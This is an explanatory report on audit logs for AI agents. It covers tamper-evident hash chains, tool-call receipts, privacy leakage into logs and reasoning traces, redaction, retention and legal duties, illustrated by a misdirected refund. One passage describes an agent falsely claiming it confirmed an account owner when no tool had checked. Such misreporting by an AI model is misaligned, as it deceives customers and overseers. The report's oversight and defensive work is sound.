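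This is well-tried technology. *Right to History (2026)* points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees that covers billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Such logs can also produce a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. A proof of inclusion shows only that a given record, such as record 3, was in the log. The shop still chooses which records to hand over, and an auditor who asks only about the payment won't learn of a warning logged a minute earlier.

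### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these parts in a prototype and measured each. Their recorder logs what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also logs the origins of the data, code and delegated authority. It omits reasoning traces, partly because providers may forbid customers to log them. It chains the records, groups every hundred into a Merkle tree, chains the roots, and publishes each chained root on a blockchain.

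The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The table gives the share of attempts that each version detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

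The hash chain missed changes only at the last record, which has no later record to reveal them. Plain JSON logs revealed no changes at all. The bottom row matters most for a dispute with an operator. In the edit and delete tests, the attacker changed a record without recomputing the hashes that followed. A capable operator would recompute them, producing a second consistent history that only anchoring detected.

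The system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per record to plain JSON logging, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper's summary gives the addition as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but these are the totals in its measurements. One record in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a group and sign its root. The workload was artificial, apart from 38 events from real programming runs, where the median addition was 14 microseconds. Model calls take seconds, so these delays would not be noticeable.

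Publishing the roots for 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers projected both costs from the computing work they measured on a test network. Their results show that blockchain anchoring is affordable, but they don't show whether it is better than simpler options, because the researchers did not build or time a version with an ordinary timestamping service.

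### Receipts for tool calls

Sometimes the false statement comes from the model. Suppose the agent had ended the refund by telling customer 1107, "I confirmed that account 70-3318 is yours." No tool call had checked this. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a way to catch such claims:

1. The scaffold runs each tool call and creates a receipt. It holds an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, and key facts from the result.
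2. The scaffold adds an HMAC, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. The model never receives the key.
3. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, and has to cite a receipt for each factual claim in its reply.
4. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the HMAC and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

If the model cites a receipt for an ownership check that never ran, the lookup finds nothing. If it makes up a complete receipt, the HMAC is wrong. If it cites the real receipt from call 4, the recorded fact is "active", with no owner, so the receipt doesn't support the ownership claim.

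Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. It caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls, compared with 65% for the best text-based method. Across all kinds of falsehood, it caught 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios, and it added about 12 milliseconds per reply. A lookup should always reveal a missing receipt, so the remaining misses probably arose in matching the model's sentences to receipts. Claude followed the citation instructions about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The checker treats replies without citations as unsupported.

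Basu states that the HMAC protects the count of results, but the published formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts, so someone could edit them without invalidating the receipt. Anyone copying the design should make the HMAC cover every field. They should also replace the HMAC with a digital signature on receipts meant for outsiders, because the same key both creates and checks an HMAC, so an auditor who can verify a receipt can also forge one.

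Receipts protect the record from the model but not from the scaffold that issues them. They also don't guarantee that a tool's answer is correct, so the €240 payment to the wrong customer would still have a valid receipt.

### The IETF draft for an audit trail format

Sharif's draft would give agent logs a common format, so that one program could check logs from many vendors. Each record is a JSON object with twelve required fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

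The August 2026 revision added a field showing whether the recorder wrote the entry before or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, every payment needs one entry beforehand with the decision to allow it and another afterwards with the result. An entry written only afterwards can't prove that any check came first. The revision also recommends that a component separate from the agent write the records in more sensitive deployments. It suggests keeping two stores, a searchable one for daily work and an append-only one run by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing them hourly or daily.

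Two features of the draft would cause problems for an investigator. First, it bans raw inputs and outputs from the record and replaces them with hashes. The refund entry would therefore contain a hash of the payment details but no amount or account number, and the shop would have to keep the full text in a separate store linked to the record. Second, each session starts a new chain with no link to the previous one, so someone could delete the whole refund session without breaking any other chain. Storing each session's final hash in a separate system would close this gap, but the draft only recommends this and does not require it.

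Sharif's draft competes with the proposal by Kühlewind and Birkholz and has no more formal standing. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual document with no working group, and the current revision expires on 19 February 2027. According to Zhao, the identity draft that a working group has adopted requires tamper-evident records, so the IETF may agree to require such records before it agrees on a format for them.

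The draft is useful as a checklist of fields, but its legal tables are unreliable. The draft dates the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems to August 2026, but Zhao reports that a July 2026 regulation postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging, as a standard on system life cycles.

### When write-once storage is enough

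The published overheads are small:

| Design | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Not measured | Working library |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.05 ms per record, in total | Mostly artificial workload |
| Basu | About 12 ms per reply | Artificial scenarios |
| Sharif | About 2 ms per record with a signature; 50–200 ms more for an outside timestamp | Figures stated in the draft |

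Computing time is therefore a poor reason to omit these protections. The greater burden falls on the people who have to guard the keys, send the deposits, run the checks and decide what to do when a check fails after an ordinary crash.

Whether that work is worthwhile depends on who will read the log. If the organization's own staff use it to find and fix faults, a separate account with write-once storage is enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues hold a similar view and consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A hash chain is easy enough to add anyway, and it catches damaged files and careless edits.

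An outside witness is useful when a reader has reason to distrust the operator. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Zorz that software vendors adopt it because it "closes deals" with customers' security teams. He has an interest in saying this because he plans to sell a witness service, and he admits that most users so far are engineers trying it out. If the parties can agree on a timestamping service, that is enough. A blockchain makes sense mainly when companies in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party, as Bindschaedler and colleagues also argue.

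On a limited budget, a second system that records the agent's important actions should still come first, because even unaltered records can mislead. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their outside log, and 33 of them would have misled a reader.

The shop could reasonably use write-once storage, one chain across all sessions, and a daily deposit of the record count and latest hash. It could start by exchanging these deposits with the software firm. The two companies would be on opposite sides of a dispute over the €240, so neither has much reason to help the other rewrite its log. Customer 1107 might still suspect them of working together, which would be less likely with a timestamping service.

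## Handling personal and confidential data in the record

A tamper-evident log also preserves every private detail written to it. The record of order 4821 identifies customer 2963, who never contacted the agent and appears only because they own the account that received the money. If customer 1107 had said they were returning the coffee machine because of a heart condition, the log would contain that too, both in the original message and in the input context of every later step.

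### How sensitive data gets in

Users type some of the personal and confidential data in the record, but tools return far more. An agent that searches a customer's notes for a payout account may get ten years of complaints, old addresses and a remark about a divorce. An investigator needs the input context as it was sent to the model, so the log has to store the whole result, including the parts the agent didn't use.

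Agents also copy private data into tool arguments unnecessarily. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each, in which an agent can see a set of private facts but needs only some of them for its task. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Such data appeared in the logs even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached the logs in 85% of scenarios and the tools in 74%, because the model discussed facts in its reasoning that it then left out of the tool call. All five models are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

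Messages between agents are another source of personal data in the record. In one healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent passed a patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The appointment confirmation it returned was harmless, so checking only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

Passwords and access keys can also end up in the log. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that anything in a model's context can end up in the conversation, in messages to other agents and in execution traces. Often nobody intended the secret to reach the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found 520 that leaked credentials. Of the 1,371 issues they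 classed as vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from debugging output. For example, a developer has a script print a key during testing and forgets to remove the line. When an agent later runs the script, the scaffold passes the printed text to the model as a tool result, and the log stores the key.

### What reasoning traces add

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied how often reasoning traces repeat private facts from the input. Each prompt gave a model an invented user's profile and asked for one item, such as the user's age, in a setting such as booking a restaurant table. The model had to decide whether sharing the item was appropriate. For three open-weight models, the researchers controlled the length of the reasoning by inserting words like "Wait," whenever a model would have stopped early. When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces containing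 private data rose by 12.35 percentage points on average, while the final answers became 9.85 points more private. A company that tested only the answers would see an improvement while more of its logged traces contained private data.

Green and colleagues instructed eight reasoning models to write placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning, but this hardly helped. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model.

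In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues put 11 types of personal data, from names to credit card numbers, in prompts to six models and then asked for the data. The models revealed it in 52.3% of trials on average when asked plainly, and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. The prompts requested the data outright, so these figures show how readily models copy data into their reasoning, but not how often a working agent would do it. For most of the models tested at several reasoning lengths, leakage jumped with even a little reasoning and then levelled off, so shortening the reasoning is not a dependable way to keep personal data out of a log.

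Private facts that the model infers are harder to control, because they may not be in any single tool result. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares an expense report. The agent reads a restaurant bill, a calendar entry for a lunch, a contact who recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. Together these suggest that the employee is looking for another job, and the agent puts this in a report to the employee's manager.

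They built 1,000 artificial tasks of this kind and gave them to four models with reasoning turned on. This produced 4,000 pairs of a trace and an answer:

| | Answer reveals the conclusion | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace reveals it | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace does not | 402 | 303 |

In 440 cases, or 11%, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Qiao and colleagues designed every task to make the inference possible, so 11% is not an estimate of the rate in real use. Even if the traces were deleted, a reader could draw the same conclusion from the tool results.

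Tool calls can reveal something about a user even without the conversation or the reasoning. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 users and had an agent run travel, health, shopping and career tasks for each. A second model then guessed 17 facts about each user, such as citizenship and religion, from the tool calls for one task. Its guesses were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% without any calls. When it saw only the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls, it scored 14.53%, so the revealing information was in the content of the calls. The model correctly guessed only 35 of 16,000 exact identifiers, such as names and phone numbers.

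### Leaving data out or blanking it

The safest way to handle a sensitive value is never to record it. Leaving credentials out of the log barely hinders an investigator, who needs only their names. Kodathala's gateway goes further and keeps secrets away from the agent. The agent writes a named placeholder in its tool call, and the gateway inserts the real key only after authorizing the call. If a key does get into a log, the team should cancel it as well as delete it, since other copies may exist.

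Other omissions can cost the investigator the case. If the shop didn't store search results, nobody could find the outdated note. Many teams therefore compromise by redacting on writing, which means that software looks for personal data in each entry and blanks it before saving. This is what the refund would look like:

| Fact in the record | Original | Blanked | Pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Customer 1107 | [customer] | Customer A |
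| Account in the note | 70-3318 | [account] | Account K |
| Account paid | 70-3318 | [account] | Account K |
| Owner of that account | Customer 2963 | [customer] | Customer B |

The blanked version looks like a correct refund because it shows a customer, an account and an owner, but not that the buyer and the owner are different people or that the account number came from the note.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how redaction affects fault diagnosis in three artificial data-processing workflows. They planted faults in 210 of 240 runs, including 60 in which the agent used records from the wrong customer. A diagnostic program found all 60 of these in the original traces but none after ordinary pattern-based redaction.

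The redaction removed information an investigator needed but didn't protect the customers well, because an intruder could use what remained. A matching program could still single out the requested customer in 225 of the 240 redacted runs. In one of those runs, the customer's email address survived in encoded form inside a notification.

Better detectors reduce the problem but don't solve it. Ahrend and colleagues compared five ways to find leaked personal data. The average share caught ranged from 32% for a simple trained classifier to 85% for a Claude Opus model acting as judge. The Opus judge was nearly perfect on text from two models but very poor on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Paraphrased leaks are also hard to detect. Of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified, 82% expressed the private fact in other words, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a medical code.

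Company secrets pose the same difficulty. *RedAct* (2026) tests a method for removing confidential know-how from traces. The method preserved 91.0% to 96.6% of elements such as final answers and tool names, but left 29.4% of the confidential items in the traces.

The team should redact the logged copy, not the agent's working text, whatever redaction method it uses. When Green and colleagues replaced private data in models' reasoning before they answered, the models became about 8 points worse at sharing the data they were supposed to share and only 3 points better at withholding the rest.

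### Consistent pseudonyms

The last column of the table still shows the error. Customer A asked for the refund, but the money went to account K, which belongs to customer B. An investigator can also see that K came from the note.

To create such pseudonyms, the shop can apply an HMAC, the keyed fingerprint used in Basu's receipts, to each identifier:

```
pseudonym = HMAC( secret key, "account" ‖ "70-3318" )
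```

The same account always gets the same pseudonym, and nobody without the key can check a guess about which account it stands for. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the diagnostic program repaired every fault from pseudonymized traces, as it did from the originals, and the matching program identified no customers. A second program, written separately, also succeeded in all 42 of its faulty runs. The privacy result should be read with caution, because the researchers wrote their pseudonymizer for the same identifier formats that the matching program searched for. A real log might also contain phrases such as "the account ending in 3318", which the pseudonymizer would have to recognize.

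The shop must also decide how many runs each key covers. With a new key for every run, customer 1107 gets a different pseudonym each time, so a reader can't easily build a profile. This matters because the guessing model of Duan and colleagues improved from 26.25% to 32.77% when it could link one user's runs across all four kinds of task. But separate keys also stop an investigator from searching for other refunds to account K. A sensible compromise is to use a key per run in everyday copies and let an approved investigator generate pseudonyms that stay the same across runs when a case requires it.

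An investigator also can't tell from the pseudonyms why the note was wrong. To learn that the shop had reassigned account 70-3318 in the spring, the investigator has to look up the real number in the payment system, so somebody must keep the key or a protected original.

For known risks, the log can hold the result of a comparison, such as "account owner is the buyer: no", instead of any identity. That line would expose the misdirected refund. Xu and colleagues found that such comparisons worked as well as pseudonyms for their original program, but the separately written program succeeded in only 39 of 42 faulty runs. A comparison helps only if a developer thought of it beforehand, and the shop had not thought of this one.

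### Encryption, access and totals

With field-level encryption, the shop encrypts sensitive fields separately from the rest of the record. A developer could read the tool names, times and errors of the refund run, while only the fraud team could decrypt the account numbers. Unlike redaction, this preserves the evidence, but an investigator must decrypt the fields before searching them for 70-3318. Some schemes always encrypt the same value to the same result, which makes searching possible without decryption but also shows every reader which entries match. If the shop loses a key, it can no longer recover the evidence encrypted with it.

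Encryption does little to protect the record if everyone has the key. The shop could require a case number and a colleague's approval before anyone opens the full text of a run, and log each access. These controls slow investigators down and make it harder to follow a hunch. For example, a reader cleared for order 4821 can't browse the previous week's refunds to see whether the same thing happened before.

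Totals can help with that. A program could compare the buyer with the account's owner for every refund since the renumbering and report only that, say, 31 out of 5,200 went to the wrong person. The shop would learn that it has a wider problem without anyone reading a customer's conversation. But someone would have to open those 31 records to repay the customers, and totals can't show problems that nobody thought to count.

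Numbers can also identify a customer. Pseudonyms had defeated the matching program, but Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs. The traces included a count of the rows the agent had selected, and in those 97 runs only one customer had that number of records. In the version that held only comparisons, removing seven counters stopped the attack without spoiling any of the original program's repairs.

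### Erasing content from a chained log

Deleting the account number from the payment record would break the hash chain, because the chain covers that record directly. A shop that may have to erase data should instead treat every record like the input contexts, storing the content separately, in encrypted form, and putting only its fingerprint, or digest, into the chain:

```
digest 2 = SHA-256( content 2 )
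h(2)     = SHA-256( h(1) ‖ 2 ‖ digest 2 )
```

An auditor can compute h(2) from the digest without seeing the content. If the shop later destroys the key to the content (crypto-erasure), the text becomes unreadable but the chain still passes its check. The auditor can tell that a second record existed, but not what it contained.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ works in nearly this way. Its chain covers digests of the content and each decision to allow or refuse a call. When content reaches its age limit, the system clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a separate event. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, though the system deletes the encrypted text rather than the key. The gateway encrypts everything under one master key, so anyone who holds that key could still read the deleted text in an old backup. If each customer or run had its own key,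 destroying it would make the backups unreadable too, provided that nobody had backed up the key.

A digest can also reveal data the shop meant to erase. Account numbers like 70-3318 have six digits, so there are only a million possibilities. Anyone with a digest of the number alone can hash all of them on an ordinary computer in about a second and find the match. Dates of birth, phone numbers, and a "yes" or "no" in a medical field can be recovered the same way. A longer record is just as exposed if an attacker already knows everything in it except one such value.

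To prevent this, the shop can mix a long random value, called a salt, into each digest:

```
digest 2 = SHA-256( salt 2 ‖ content 2 )
```

It stores the salt with the encrypted content and destroys both together. Without the salt, guessing the account number no longer works. The salt has to be secret and different for each record, because a salt left in the open log would barely slow an attacker down.

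Some information survives even a careful erasure. The chain may still show that a customer's run took place at 10:42, called a payment tool and required no human approval. Copies of the erased data may also exist at the model provider, in the payment system, in a developer's debugging traces, or in a file exported for an earlier complaint. The shop needs a list of these places so that it doesn't erase one copy and assume it has erased them all.

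Someone could also use erasure as an excuse to destroy evidence. The log should therefore record who ordered each erasure and on what grounds, and the shop should suspend erasure for any run in dispute.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the shop's log because the log contains information about identifiable people. The GDPR still applies if the shop uses pseudonyms that it can reverse. The shop decides why and how to keep the log, so it has most of the duties. A software firm that only stores the data for the shop has to follow the shop's instructions.

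*Purpose limitation* means the shop must decide what the log is for and tell its customers. If the stated purpose is to investigate errors and complaints, the shop can't simply reuse the conversations to target advertising.

*Minimisation* limits the data to what that purpose requires, which can still include detailed logs. The shop can argue that it needs the full input context when an agent pays out money, because without it nobody could explain the misdirected €240. That argument would be much harder to make for an agent that only gives out opening hours. Article 25 also requires companies to build such limits into their systems and make them the default. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply minimisation inside the system, counting it as a failure when one agent passes another more data than the task needs.

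The EU has stricter rules for personal data about health, religion and some other subjects. In 2022, its Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveals such facts indirectly. They could therefore apply to a reasoning trace in which an agent infers a customer's illness from a shopping list.

Customers have a *right of access*. If customer 1107 asks for a copy of their personal data in the log, the shop normally has one month to provide it. That data can include what the model wrote about the customer in its reasoning. But the same run contains the account details of customer 2963, which the shop would have to mask in the copy to respect that customer's rights. Masking is far easier when the log labels each value with the person it concerns than when it stores long blocks of text.

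The *right to erasure* has exceptions. Customer 2963 might ask the shop to delete all trace of the payment. The shop could refuse for as long as it needs the record to recover the money or defend itself against customer 1107, because the GDPR exempts data that is necessary for legal claims. It also exempts data that the law requires a company to keep. These exceptions cover only what is necessary, so the dispute over the refund wouldn't justify keeping an unrelated conversation with customer 2963 about a broken kettle.

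### Employees in the log

Agent logs also record the people who work with the agents. A log can show how long a manager looked at a payment before approving it, or every question a programmer asked a coding agent, including the clumsy ones. An investigator needs some of this data because approvals are part of the delegation chain, but an employer could also use it to rank its staff.

Employees can rarely refuse, so their consent is usually a weak legal basis for logging their personal data. The employer generally has to show a legitimate need that outweighs the intrusion, and national law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer had read an engineer's private messages, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the employer had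 told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

Access logs also contain personal data about staff, because they name the employees who read customers' records. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S asked who had looked at his data, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to know when and why the bank's staff had consulted it. He was not entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights.

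The shop can replace staff names with consistent pseudonyms and give the key to someone outside the employees' line of management. An investigator would still notice that approver C had accepted 40 refunds in ten minutes. The shop should also rule out using the log for routine performance reviews, and say so in writing before it starts recording.

### Full or minimal capture

One argument for full capture is that it is hard to know beforehand which detail will matter, as with the note in the refund. Another is that a shop can add protection later, for example by making a pseudonymized copy of a full encrypted record, but can't restore details it has blanked out.

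Those who favour minimal capture reply that a detailed log puts everyone whose data it holds at risk, while only a few runs ever need investigating. Someone may steal the log, or the company may find new uses for it. The leakage studies strengthen their case by showing that a log can contain sensitive conclusions about customers that they never stated and that redaction often misses.

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, one version of the log held only technical data, such as counts, settings and error messages. From it, the diagnostic program found 115 of 120 structural faults, such as incomplete scans and wrong settings, but none of the 60 that involved the wrong customer. Minimal capture is therefore good enough for diagnosing many breakdowns, but poor for cases where the system runs smoothly and does the wrong thing to somebody.

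The case for full capture is stronger when an agent can move money, change medical records, alter live software or take other actions that are hard to undo, particularly if the harm may fall on someone who never used the agent. The case for minimal capture is stronger when an agent only reads and answers, especially if people confide in it, as they might in a health or counselling service. Minimal capture is also the better choice for a small company that can't keep a detailed log secure. However, it can miss harmful advice, which an agent can give without any side effect and which would show only in the text. A service that keeps a minimal log could let users save the conversation themselves and attach it to a complaint.

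One company may need to keep the full content of some runs but not others. A shop's agent might both answer questions about opening hours and pay refunds, and nobody can tell at the start of a run which it will do. The scaffold could encrypt the full content of every run as it happens, keep it if the agent calls a tool with side effects, and otherwise destroy the key shortly after the run ends.

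## Storage volume, retention periods and legal duties

Once the shop decides to keep the full content of runs that pay out money, it has to work out how to store that content and when to delete it. Storage is cheap if the scaffold avoids saving the same text repeatedly. Deciding when to delete the content is harder, because some harm is discovered late and data protection law discourages keeping personal data for long.

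### How quickly an agent's log grows

A scaffold sends the model almost the whole history again at every step, and an investigator needs each of those inputs as the model received it. Suppose each call adds *k* tokens to the context. The first input has *k* tokens, the second has 2*k*, and the last of *n* calls has *nk*. A log that saves every input in full therefore holds:

```
k + 2k + 3k + … + nk  =  k · n(n+1)/2  tokens
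```

For a run of 50 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, at four bytes a token:

```
every input in full      2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 2,550,000 tokens ≈ 10.2 MB
each new piece once      2,000 × 50          =   100,000 tokens ≈  0.4 MB
```

The first figure is 25.5 times the second, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. At 200 calls, the figures are 161 MB and 1.6 MB, a ratio of about 100.

The formula leaves out the standing instructions and tool definitions, which the scaffold also sends with every call. If they come to 10,000 tokens, they add another 2 MB to the 50-call run. Summarizing old messages makes the log smaller, because the inputs stop growing and the log then grows only in proportion to the number of calls.

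A company with 100,000 such runs a day would write about 1 TB a day with full copies, or 40 GB with each piece stored once. Amazon's list price for ordinary cloud storage in its main US region has long been about $0.023 per gigabyte a month. At that rate, without volume discounts, the bills would be:

| | Every input in full | Each piece once |
|---|---|---|
| Written per day | 1.02 TB | 40 GB |
| Held after 180 days | 184 TB | 7.2 TB |
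| Monthly bill at that point | about $4,200 | about $170 |
| Held after a year | 372 TB | 14.6 TB |
| Monthly bill at that point | about $8,600 | about $340 |

Searchable log services cost far more because they charge for taking in data. At a typical list price of $0.50 per gigabyte, the full copies would cost about $15,000 a month before storage, and the deduplicated ones $600. It makes sense to keep the text in plain storage and send the search service only small fields such as times, tool names and run identifiers.

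Even storing repeated text every time it appears costs little compared with running the model. Storing 10.2 MB for a year at $0.023 per GB per month costs about a third of a cent. If the model's provider charged $1 per million input tokens, processing the same run would cost $2.55, or perhaps a tenth of that with discounts for repeated text. Teams that don't log inputs because of the cost probably haven't tried storing each piece only once.

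### Saving space without losing evidence

To store each piece once, the scaffold divides the input context into parts, such as the instructions, a message, or a tool call with its result. It saves each part under its hash, and the step record then lists the hashes in order. For two steps of the refund, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
step 4   [ 7be0  22c9  a41f  51d3  e60b  3d88 ]
step 5   [ 7be0  22c9  a41f  51d3  e60b  3d88  90ac ]
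```

The list for step 5 repeats everything from step 4 and adds 90ac, the account check. The piece 3d88 contains the note about account 70-3318. The shop stores the note once and can still rebuild the exact input for either step.

Over 50 calls, the lists contain 1,275 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 41 kB, about a tenth of the size of the text. In very long runs, each step can store only a reference to the previous step's list and the hash of the new piece.

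The main danger is that one lost piece damages every step that refers to it, so the store needs a backup. Sharing pieces between customers also conflicts with the privacy measures of the previous section, because two customers' copies of the same text no longer match once the shop encrypts them with different keys or hashes them with different salts. The shop should therefore share pieces only within a run, apart from instructions and tool definitions that contain no personal data. It loses little of the storage saving this way, since nearly all the repetition is within runs.

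*Compression* usually shrinks text to a third of its size or less without losing any data. It has to happen before encryption, because encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses. Compression doesn't replace deduplication, because the common format gzip can only find repeated text within the previous 32 kB. The last input of the 50-call run is 400 kB long and mostly repeats the input before it, but gzip can't match text that far back.

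*Cheaper storage tiers* can bring the price down to about $1 per terabyte a month. Amazon's cheapest archive takes 12 to 48 hours to return a file, and Amazon charges for at least 180 days of storage even if the customer deletes the file sooner. The delay is tolerable for opening one known run, but it is a nuisance for an investigator who wants to search six months of runs for the string "70-3318" and has to restore all of them first. Keeping an index of small fields in ordinary storage avoids most of this trouble.

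*Shortening tool results* is riskier. If the log keeps only the first thousand characters of each result, the note may be in the part it drops. For a large file or image, the log can hold a hash and a reference instead, but only if the system that stores the file keeps that exact version for as long as the log exists.

Sampling runs at random when they start would probably lose the refund, as it would with debugging traces. If the scaffold instead decides at the end whether to keep a run, it has to hold the whole run until then and may lose it in a crash, which matters more for agents that work for hours. With either method, a team should keep or discard each run as a whole, including all its subagents, or the log will contain fragments of many runs and few complete ones.

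### Why actions with side effects need a complete record

A sample is good for estimating rates. Suppose a shop's agent pays 2,000 refunds, 20 of them to the wrong person, and the shop keeps the agent's records for a 10% sample. The shop will find about two of the misdirected refunds and can estimate an error rate of around 1%. The payment system might help it trace the other 18, but nobody could establish what the agent had read before making those payments.

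Sampling also prevents auditors from finding deleted entries by comparing the log with the payment system. A payment without a log entry is a warning sign only if the log is supposed to contain every payment. If the sampler drops nine out of ten entries, auditors can't tell whether a missing entry was dropped or deleted.

The shop should therefore record every call to a tool with side effects, including calls that failed or that the scaffold refused, and log each one immediately instead of at the end of the run. Some tools that seem only to read data also have side effects. For example, a web request can send a customer's data to another company's server in the URL.

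Runs that only look things up and answer are better candidates for sampling. Even with sampling, a short entry for every run, with its time, versions and tool names, takes almost no storage and lets the shop confirm that the run took place.

### Choosing a retention period

A retention period has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the legal minimum, if there is one, or the time needed to discover and investigate harm, whichever is longer. The upper limit comes mainly from data protection. The GDPR forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires, and longer retention exposes more data if the logs are stolen.

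Customer 1107 will notice within weeks that €240 has not arrived, but other harm takes longer to notice. A job applicant whom an agent rejected may learn only a year later that it turned down similar people for the same bad reason. A flaw that a programming agent put into a payment system can go months without causing harm. Legal claims last even longer. In Germany, an ordinary claim expires three years after the end of the year in which it arose and the claimant learned of it, so customer 1107 could normally sue over the refund until the end of 2029.

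The cause can also be much older than the harm, as with the ten-month-old note about account 70-3318. If the agent wrote that note during an earlier run, an organization that deletes its logs after six months would still have the note but no record of where it came from. When a run writes notes or memories for later use, the retention period for its logs should start when the agent can no longer read those notes or memories.

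When the lower limit on retention is longer than the upper one, the shop can keep less detail for longer. It might delete the conversation after a year and keep only the payment, the account, the approval and a reference to the policy. Those records would be enough to defend or settle most claims about who received the money, but they wouldn't explain why the agent chose that account. The crypto-erasure described earlier lets the shop delete the detail without breaking the hash chain.

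### What the model provider keeps

Model providers usually keep copies of inputs and outputs only for short periods, though some deployers assume a copy will be available. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms let it keep the inputs and outputs of business customers' model calls for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic deleted them within 30 days, and Google kept those of its paid Gemini service for 55 days. Providers can keep content they suspect of breaking their rules for longer, up to two years in Anthropic's case. These periods vary by model and feature, and providers revise them, so a deployer should rely on its own current contract.

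Large customers can also apply for *zero data retention*, an agreement under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after returning the answer, except where the law or an abuse investigation requires it. Features that depend on stored data, such as continuing a saved conversation, may stop working or fall outside the agreement.

A deployer that relies on the provider's copy has several problems:

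- The copy will often be gone before anyone reports the harm.
- Providers keep their abuse-monitoring copies for themselves. A customer can normally retrieve only what it asked the provider to store.
- The copy covers only the model calls, so it lacks approvals and the state of accounts before and after.
- The provider decides when to delete it.

Dai and colleagues could check their log against the provider's stored copies, but a zero data retention agreement removes that independent record. Such an agreement is still a reasonable choice for sensitive data, provided the deployer keeps a good log of its own.

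### When a court stops deletion

A lawsuit can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The newspaper wanted to search the logs for reproductions of its articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users who were not involved in the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

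The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and model calls by business customers on standard terms. It did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were also exempt.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that the court approved in October. The data it had already set aside stayed available for the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the news organizations had identified. The parties then disputed who could read the logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

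For more than four months, a 30-day deletion period in a contract did not guarantee that data would be deleted after 30 days. A company that promises customers a deletion date should mention this exception. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular runs, known as a legal hold, which has to stop the automatic destruction of keys as well as files. If it can pause deletion only for its whole log, it may have to keep everyone's data because of one dispute.

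### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes logging duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after release, and letting the deployer watch its operation.

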